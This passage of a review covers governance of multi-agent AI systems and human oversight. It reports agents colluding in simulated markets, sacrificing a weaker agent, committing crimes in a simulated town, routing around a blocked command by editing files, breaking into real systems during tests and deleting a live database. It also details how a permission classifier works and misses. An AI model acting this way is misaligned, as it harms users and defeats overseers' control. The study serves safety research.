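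The effect is small, but it could matter where a numeric threshold determines which actions are supervised. A preparer that knows about the $5,000 approval threshold might start drafting payments just below it. The company could keep the number in the guard and out of the prompt, but the preparer would then be unable to plan for approvals.

Asking agents to maximise total welfare did not always make allocation more efficient. With no cap, GPT-4.1 Mini agents reached an efficiency of 0.825 under that instruction, compared with 0.997 when each served its own principal. Some welfare-maximising agents reasoned that they should request enough for the whole system, which misdirected the shared capacity. A hidden cap raised these agents' efficiency to 0.958. Abdullah X found this pattern only after the main analysis and proposes a dedicated experiment to check it.

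### Who bears the loss when a group fails

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen varies what happens to the agents when their group misses a target, a rule that designers can easily overlook. The software might cut one agent's budget, give its work to another agent or shut it down. Chen represents all such losses as elimination from a game.

Three agents hold 12 units between them. In each of three rounds, they can contribute to a common fund that must reach a threshold. The prompt tells each agent to survive and become the richest. If the fund is still short after the first or second round, a rule may eliminate one agent, whose remaining units are lost. If it is short after the third, the game eliminates everyone. Chen compares five rules:

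- All or nothing: no agent leaves before the end.
- Random: the game eliminates an agent by lot.
- Vote: the agents choose whom to eliminate.
- Poorest: the agent with the fewest remaining units leaves.
- Richest: the agent with the most remaining units leaves.

Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the threshold is 10. The two richer agents could fund it by themselves, but under the "poorest" rule, an agent that contributes a lot in the first round might become the poorest. Both are safer if they contribute nothing until the game eliminates the agent with 1 unit, and then fund the threshold.

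Seven models played 33,924 games, covering 228 combinations of resources and thresholds. The table shows the average share of agents that each rule eliminated:

| Model | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 32% | 34% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
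| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0% | 9% | 8% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 18% | 35% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

The choice of rule made a difference of at least 22 percentage points for every model, but no rule was safest for all of them. "All or nothing" was best for six models and eliminated no agents in five of them. It failed for the two most capable models in the set, whose agents sometimes waited for others to pay.

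Gemini 3 Pro did best under the "richest" rule, which gives the richest agent a reason to fund the threshold immediately. Four other models did worst under that rule. GPT-4.1 Mini's agents often contributed just enough to avoid being the richest, which left the fund slightly short. Under the "vote" rule, GPT-5.1's agents kept their units for bargaining instead of contributing them.

The "poorest" rule was not clearly the safest for any model in any of the 228 situations. One agent explained that by contributing nothing it would "ensure A remains the strictly poorest participant and is eliminated".

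### What happens when a rule names the loser

Chen then tested how much the wording of the "poorest" rule mattered, using GPT-5.1 in 17 of the situations. Some agents read that the poorest agent would bear the loss. Others read a version that did not say who would bear it, although the software applied the same rule. In single-round games, naming the loser raised the rate at which the poorest agent lost from 22% to 81%. Average contributions fell from 129% of the threshold to 29%.

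Chen concludes that naming a target leads agents to sacrifice it, and that the payoffs do not explain the effect because they were equal. But only one group was told that the poorest agent would lose. An agent with 6 units that is told this knows it is fairly safe. Without that information, it has to consider that it might lose, so ordinary self-interest could explain much of the difference.

Anonymity gave much less protection in three-round games. The poorest agent lost in 65% of anonymous games, compared with 87% when the rule named it. Chen found that agents often worked out the hidden rule from the first elimination, and at least one did so in 43 of 44 games. However, most losses occurred in the first round, before the agents had seen any elimination. Longer games also make waiting less risky, which probably explains more of the increase than agents working out the rule.

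Changes in tone had little effect. Removing dramatic language left the rate at 84%, and replacing the competitive goal with a cooperative one lowered it to 68%. Anonymity also had a disadvantage under the "richest" rule, raising the share of agents eliminated in three-round games by 29 percentage points. This happened because the richest agent no longer had information showing that it had a reason to pay.

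The game has only three agents, which cannot communicate, and real losses are rarely so drastic. Chen therefore recommends reusing the procedure but not the numbers, and testing again whenever the model, prompt or rule changes. A company that cuts the budget of whichever agent has processed the fewest invoices would have good reason to run such a test, because one agent always loses under its rule.

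### Fines in a simulated market

Institutional AI proposes fining agents that break rules, which none of these treatments did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested that idea in a market with two products and two firms, each run by an AI agent. Every round, the agents choose how much of each product to make, and prices fall as total output rises. Their instructions are to maximise long-run profit. Unlike the colluding supervisor and worker in Tirole's model, they cannot send each other messages or secret payments, but they can still divide the market by each specialising in a different product.

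The researchers measured how concentrated the sales of each product were and how far each firm specialised. They compared the results with what economic theory predicts for firms that act independently, and graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs for each of three treatments:

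- No governance.
- A written constitution, which told the agents not to coordinate, divide the market or restrict output.
- Enforced sanctions. Software issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm.

| | No governance | Constitution | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
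| Average grade, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average grade, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average grade, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average grade, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

The constitution helped with Grok-4 Fast but made collusion worse with GPT-5 Mini. A written rule had worked far better in the POLIS study, perhaps because the planner lost at most one point by obeying it and the permitted alternatives were clear. In the market, the agents had to maximise profit while avoiding a profitable strategy. A firm that can make one product more cheaply also has an innocent reason to specialise, so it is harder to tell when the rule applies.

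The threat of sanctions did not deter the agents completely. The software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs. Total profits were 16% lower than without governance, partly because of the fines.

The fines may not explain all of the improvement, because agents in the sanctions treatment also received a notice each round with their current standing and advice to diversify their products. Agents with the constitution received the same text every round. A treatment with notices but no fines would show how much the fines added.

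The software also looked for concentration and specialisation, the same signs the researchers used to grade collusion. Neither measure would reveal collusion if two firms split both products evenly but kept output low to raise prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to get around fixed thresholds.

### Agents that punishment does not deter

Fines gave the market agents a reason to comply because their goal was profit. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, studied punishment where one agent's instructions called for conflict. Ten agents running on Grok 4.20, with reasoning switched off, live in a simulated town. They can work, talk and vote, but also punch, intimidate, steal and set fire to buildings. The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods before the main runs. One of their four studies compared these treatments,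 with five runs of each:

| Treatment | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions, if a report can be proved | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, with a signed record that proves every valid report | 260 | 9 |
| A guard that refuses crimes | 0 | 0 |

Anchor, an agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", made 36 of the 37 attempts that the guard blocked. With sanctions, the other agents committed fewer crimes, but Anchor committed more. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report against it as further conflict rather than a penalty to avoid.

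The sanctions had little chance to work in this study, because victims had to go to a police station and reported at most 16% of crimes. In a follow-up study, victims could report from anywhere, and the signed record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when proof depended on witnesses. Agents committed fewer crimes with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs, but after half of all sanctions, the same agent committed another crime within about one hour of game time. Offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them.

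A fine may also fail to deter a payer that has followed a fraudster's hidden instruction, but a guard could still block the transfer.

A central service that enforces the rules protects everyone only if its operator is honest. In the last study, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran this service. When that organisation cheated, the service let the organisation's agents commit 71 crimes and upheld all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When every organisation checked a shared signed record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes and no false convictions in ten runs. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind this record, and the agents had no way to attack it, so an independent test would be valuable.

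Punishment also failed to improve cooperation among AI agents in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) at any model size tested, including one with 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The agents choose how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone, and can then pay to punish others. This option helps groups of people sustain their contributions.

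### How far the results depend on the model

These differences support an objection to the institutional approach. If the same rule protects Gemini 3 Pro and endangers Claude Haiku 4.5, the model may matter more than the rule, and results from one model may not apply to another.

Other experiments add to this concern. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which agents chose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. Models trained to reason chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the other group and cooperated. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that some models fail to help others even when helping costs them nothing. Tiny incentives helped when models understood the task but would not cooperate, and explicit procedures helped when models had trouble carrying it out.

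Better models may still fail to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, recent models consistently did not cooperate in one-off games where each player gains by betraying the others. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that binding contracts and mediation raised cooperation in these games far more than repeated play or reputation did.

The objection is strongest for rules that work through an agent's choices, such as prompts, votes and fines. Enforced sanctions reduced collusion in all six market line-ups, but those involved only three models, all with the same goal. The objection is weaker for guards, because the provenance guard in the POLIS study prevented every violation by all seven models, and the choice of model affected only how often it intervened. A company that changes its model can therefore keep a sound guard, but it should retest its prompts and incentives.

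Guards can enforce only what a designer can define and check. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that the agents' own values must cover what guards cannot. Several of them also co-wrote the position paper on institutional design, so they see good values as an addition to good rules, not a replacement.

They give the example of two firms whose agents build software together. The contract can require each agent to contribute, but it cannot measure effort. Suppose that high effort by one agent creates $6 of value, which the firms share equally, and uses $4 of its own firm's computing budget. Its firm then loses $1 (3 − 4), although the two firms together gain $2 (6 − 4). An agent that considers only its own firm will make little effort. If it also gives the total payoff a weight of *λ*, it will make the effort when

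> −1 + 2*λ* > 0,

which means that any weight above 0.5 is enough.

Huang and colleagues prove that when rules do not distinguish between situations that call for different actions, self-interested agents can fall short of the best outcome under every available rule. They assume that in some of these situations, no available rule makes the best outcome stable for such agents. They acknowledge that this assumption fails if a contract can cover every relevant circumstance or attach large enough payments to the right outcome. The theorem therefore does not establish how often real rules leave such a gap. In their simulations, agents that gave weight to others' welfare preserved a shared resource better than selfish agents, with every type of contract and every model tested.

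Selfish agents can exploit agents with these values, so Huang and colleagues call for ways to verify how cooperative an agent is. In the invoice system, a preparer that gives weight to the company's interests might question an odd invoice even if it satisfies every written rule. But a fraudster with a convincing story might also persuade that preparer more easily, so the payer would still need a guard that checks the register.

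## Studies of people who approve and supervise AI actions

Many systems rely on a person, such as the finance officer in the invoice system, to decide cases that guards cannot. How much protection the officer adds depends on how often people in that position stop a bad action.

### How people and machines share control

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. They ranked the ways of dividing such work on a ten-level scale, which later researchers usually give in roughly this form:

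| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2–4 | Suggests every option, a few options or one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, only on request, or only when it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

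An approval gate is at level 5, where a draft waits until an officer approves it. Level 6 could use the same screen, but the draft would go out even if the officer were away.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, because a single number for the whole task would not show which parts the machine does. In the invoice system, the reader gathers information, the preparer analyses it, the officer chooses an action and the payer carries it out.

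Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested different levels of automation in a simulated control task. While the computer worked normally, people did best when it carried out the actions. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves had more trouble recovering.

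These schemes describe designs better than they predict operators' behaviour. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the schemes may not match how operators behave in complex systems, where trust and teamwork also matter.

### Five roles for the person

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, apply the idea to current agents and name each level after the user's role. Their examples imply different needs for visibility and control:

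| Role | What the person must see | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The whole task, and each suggestion before the agent acts on it | Plan the work, call on the agent, accept or reject its suggestions |
| Collaborator | The shared plan and the agent's progress | Edit the plan, divide up the tasks, take over the agent's part at any time |
| Consultant | The agent's plan, its findings so far and its questions | Give advice, ask for changes, pause the agent |
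| Approver | The action that needs a decision, and the plan it belongs to | Choose in advance which actions need approval, then allow or refuse them |
| Observer | A log of the agent's activity | Switch the agent off in an emergency |

Feng and colleagues illustrate all five roles with the same model, tools and request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The agent asks a user in the consultant role what kind of report would be useful, but asks an approver only to confirm a format it has already picked. The designer therefore decides how much autonomy an agent has, and even a very capable agent can have a person as its operator. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that companies build for their own use, adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises.

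The finance officer is an approver. Feng and colleagues list several unsolved problems with this role. An approver who is otherwise barely involved in the work may start approving requests without reading them, and a misaligned agent could exploit this. The agent may also fail to recognise which of its actions are important enough to need approval.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Users of the agent Claude Code often have to approve its actions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, manual mode requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews actions instead.

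Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the two. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

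The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Requiring both the classifier and the testers to approve each command would have stopped 89.6% of commands instead of 89%, because the testers blocked only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. In the off-switch game, an AI also has less reason to wait for a human's decision if the human allows nearly everything.

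Anthropic's usage data suggests that real users are not very selective either, since they approve 97% of permission prompts. But we can't infer carelessness from this figure alone, because most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they clearly read many of them, although they may be rejecting plans because they want something different, not because they see a danger.

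Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the approval step. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow every command and another 43% whose rules, such as one that allows any Python program, have almost the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

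Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the automatic ones.

### What the classifier sees

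The classifier is a guard that has to judge each case and can be wrong, unlike a guard that compares an account number with a register. Its designers tried to prevent errors by limiting the information it receives.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the original version, in which the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore cannot get an action approved by writing, for example, that the user has already agreed to it, and instructions hidden in a web page or file never reach the classifier. If such an instruction causes the agent to try to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can still detect that the user did not ask for this.

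Anthropic tested two other arrangements. When the classifier was also given the explanations and results, it did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. However, without the results, the classifier cannot check where the agent got its information. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

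An action passes through up to four checks:

1. Software allows tools that only read or search, along with anything the user's narrower permission rules cover.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and undo these later.
3. For everything else, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the answer is to block, the classifier considers the same information again with more reasoning and makes the final decision.

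On 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, the second look reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. However, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

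After a block, the agent can look for a safer way to finish the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user. This limits repeated attempts like those that defeated the label guard in Abdullah X's experiments.

When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so almost any action can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instruction when the first agent sends it, while the user's original request is still visible. It also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first, in case a hidden instruction has taken control of the second agent.

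By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more facts about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. These facts help it judge the effect of an action without reading the agent's arguments.

### Limits and criticism of the comparison

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they risked none of their own work. Some may have assumed that no command in a test environment could do real damage. A developer whose own files are at risk might look more carefully, so the 13.6% may be too low for real work. But it may be too high for some users, because people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them.

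The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with people tiring of prompts, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may instead have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when each tester would see the dangerous command.

The experiment's results also include only how many dangerous commands each side blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% suggests that Anthropic's classifier is much more selective, but that figure comes from an earlier version tested on different commands.

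The comparison of flagged sessions is weaker evidence. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have differed in experience or in the work they gave the agent. The sample also includes only sessions that the safety software flagged, from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data. If the software flags harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other, the two percentages are not comparable.

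Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave it running for longer. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiment. Willison points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully.

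Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, tested the classifier alone by inserting artificial attacks into records of coding work. After Anthropic made changes in response, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, hidden instructions never succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. They succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude models with no permission checks, so the models themselves account for most of that result.

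besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a less favourable result from a stress test with deliberately ambiguous permissions. When agents lacked the command they expected to use, they often got the same effect by editing a project file. Such edits skip the classifier and made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. The test counted them as misses. Users can often undo an edit, but not if an automatic process acts on the file first. For this reason, an edit to the supplier register in the invoice system would be dangerous.

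### When people and AI do better together

Far fewer experiments have tested whether people catch rare dangerous commands than have compared how well people, AI systems and combinations of the two make ordinary decisions or produce work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that made this comparison, published between 2020 and mid-2023.

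Hedges' *g* is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a small correction for sample size. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). On average, an organisation that cared only about the measured performance would have done better to choose the stronger of the two than to combine them.

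It mattered who was stronger. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, adding a person lowered performance (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

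In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's advice. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an approval gate meant to let a person correct a more capable agent has a problem, because that person may be worse at judging when to trust the agent.

Human-AI combinations lost performance on decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). On tasks that involved creating something, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.19) but could have been due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

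*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a newer version of the 2024 analysis that AI agents update automatically. It covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new, and includes only generative AI. As in the 2024 analysis, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, performed better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second estimate uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. It is more negative than the 2024 estimate, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the difference does not show that teamwork has become worse.

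In the new analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, too few to show an effect. Explanations were also associated with larger improvements over people working alone in the new analysis. Both findings come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between them could explain the results. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only small samples.

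These averages are only a rough guide to approvals. Most of the experiments measured performance over many ordinary decisions, but an officer may add value by stopping one disastrous payment a year. A company may also need a person to take responsibility, however accurate the AI is.

### Following the machine's lead

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests without enough checking. Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation "misuse" and say it leads people to miss problems and make biased decisions. Workload and the reliability of the automation both affect how well people monitor it. An officer who has to review forty drafts from an agent that is nearly always right would find it hard to notice the rare error.

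Experts are susceptible too, even in their own field. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment with 50 specialists in measuring cause and effect. Each used Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to continue it. The task included four choices, each between two reasonable methods. One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

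A coin flip decided which method the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that method. The specialists, who did not know about the coin flip, chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. The agent's preference also made them much more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

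Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and specialists with no strong view may have seen little reason to argue. The experiment does not show that they would have accepted a clearly bad method. When Herdagdelen and colleagues directly tested the agent's effect on the final recommendation, it was smaller and could have been due to chance. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

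The experiment still raises a problem for anyone who audits approvals. An officer who approves a payment may give a sensible reason that came from the preparer's description, and asking the officer to explain the decision would not reveal where the reason came from.

Interfaces can make people think before they see or accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such designs with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked the most effective designs least. A delay on every permission prompt would probably lead more users to turn the prompts off.

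### Where to place approvals

The evidence favours asking people for few approvals rather than many, although no experiment has randomly varied the number. People's attention is limited even where they use agents most heavily. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that non-technical employees there would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

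A classifier can select which actions a person should review. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. If a person reviews every action, one in 1,000 will be dangerous. With the error rates from March, a classifier would flag about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so about one in six of the actions the person reviews would be dangerous.

This helps only if the person checks the flagged cases carefully. A reviewer who released 86% of dangerous actions, as the testers did, would let through most of those the classifier caught. Auto mode therefore never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside destination. To take these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The invoice system could likewise prevent the officer from approving a payment to an unregistered account. Adding the account would be a separate step that requires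 the officer to call the supplier.

People seem to give plans more attention than single commands, and a plan shows how the steps fit together, which the specialists in Hagag and colleagues' browser tests could not see. But the 39% rejection rate does not show that people notice dangerous plans. A direct test would be to hide one harmful step in a plan and count how many people stop it. Approval of a plan also cannot cover everything the agent discovers later, and the classifier's misses show how easily software can mistake a general request for consent to a specific action. A designer could ask for approval of the plan and still require a separate decision for each action that would be hard to reverse.

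Whether a person should review an action before or after it happens depends mainly on whether it can be undone. Reviewing afterward suits a draft or an edit that nobody has used yet, and it lets the person examine several changes together. Most bank transfers need review beforehand because they are hard to reverse. These studies did not directly compare review before and after an action, so this advice is based on the consequences of a mistake rather than on measurements of how well people review at each point.

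## Records of deployed systems and incidents

Usage data give some idea of how closely people watch deployed agents and how often those agents take irreversible actions. Incident reports describe cases where nobody stopped an agent in time.

### How long agents work before someone steps in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session. Others come from its public API, which companies use to build their own agents on Claude models. Anthropic sees only separate tool calls in the API data.

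In Claude Code, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds. In October 2025, fewer than one turn in a thousand lasted at least 25 minutes. By January 2026, more than one in a thousand lasted at least 45 minutes. The longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to the increase.

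Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work and step in when necessary. It adds that they may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

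Many of these interruptions probably have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Dangerous actions are not listed among the five most common reasons, although some corrections may have prevented one. Interrupting also works only before an action is complete. A finance officer watching the payer can halt a long batch of drafts, but a single transfer may finish before the officer has read it.

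Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

A Claude model classified 998,481 tool calls from the API. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, but a small share of calls can still carry a high risk. If the invoice system makes 124 calls to read, check and draft for every transfer it sends, the irreversible calls that can lose money make up only 0.8% of the total.

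The 73% is probably too high, because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But a company may also review an agent's work in a later step that Anthropic cannot see. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the result before using it, so the figures may not apply to payments.

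### What developers disclose about their agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles public information, as of the end of 2025, on 30 widely used agents: 12 chat applications, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms on which companies build agents for their own work. These products differ in when they ask for the user's approval. Some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands. Several browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying, while Perplexity's Comet continues without asking at such steps once the user has made a request.

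On the company platforms, people choose the triggers, actions and guardrails in advance. An event such as a new email can then start the agent with nobody involved. The invoice system's reader works this way. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without approval. Whoever configures such an agent has to anticipate the situations that a supervisor would otherwise handle as they arose.

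Developers document some controls far more often than others:

| Control | Agents with public documentation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A detailed record of actions with visible reasoning | 10 |
| A sandbox or separate virtual machine | 9 |
| Built-in limits on what tools can do | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Safety testing by an outside party | 3 |

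Four agents that run autonomously have no documented stop mechanism. Some company platforms only let users stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A company that suspected its payer agent would then have to shut down the reader and preparer agents too, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

The index measures disclosure, so a control missing from the table may still exist. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four developers sent substantive comments on their entries. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, so customers often cannot compare the products' safeguards from public information and may have to test them.

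### What companies say they allow

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent said their organisations now let AI make some decisions and take some actions that needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes, although 84% claimed they could see how AI systems access data.

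The survey comes from an Illumio report that covered 10 markets (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Illumio sells tools for containing security breaches (Security MEA, *Illumio Redefines Breach Containment for the AI Era*), so it benefits if customers worry about what agents can reach.

An organisation that dropped the approval requirement for one minor action could give the same answer as one that lets agents send money without approval, so the 70% figure does not show that these organisations have given up approvals. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports another survey, in which 77% of companies hesitate to let AI act without human approval. Both results can be true, because companies may hesitate over some actions and have stopped checking others.

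A quarter of Illumio's respondents named explicitly defining permitted actions as one of their two main controls. The others may also do this, since they could name only two. But 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

Surveys give different figures for how common problems with AI agents are, partly because they count different things. In Illumio's survey, 76% of organisations had experienced an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year, which includes bad recommendations whether or not anyone followed them. Only 24% said that AI had produced or triggered an unauthorised action. TechInformed describes a survey of 202 decision-makers for the security vendor Cequence, in which 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or access. More than half of those cases were near misses. AAP reports a figure of 98% for disruptive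 incidents, from a survey of more than 800 business decision-makers supported by the data-security company Rubrik. These percentages also count organisations, so a company with one incident in a million actions counts the same as one with an incident every day.

Audits are also weaker when agents use employees' accounts. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey paid for by the security company Aembit, more than two thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's. An approval gate depends on this distinction. If the preparer can act through the finance officer's account, the log may show an approval that the officer never gave, and the payer's guard will accept it.

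### Incidents and the four design decisions

Reports by the people who ran the agents give more detail than surveys. The August 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes agents that acted against real people and organisations during one of AISI's tests. In September, Anthropic assessed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems, also during tests.

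In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the SaaStr community for people who run software companies, described on X how a coding agent made by Replit had deleted a live database.

| Case | Role | What the agent could see | What it could do | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Solve a security challenge on a simulated network | The challenge and the open internet, but no rule against involving real people | Use the internet freely, with the developers' misuse filters off | Limits on outside connections, and monitoring during the run |
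| Anthropic | Find a secret on a fictional organisation's computer | A false statement that it had no internet access, no list of permitted targets, and signs that the internet was real | Use the internet because of a configuration error, with misuse filters off | A test of the network beforehand, and monitoring during the run |
| Replit | Build a business application | An instruction to change nothing without permission | Run commands on the live database | A separate database for development, or a guard against deletion |

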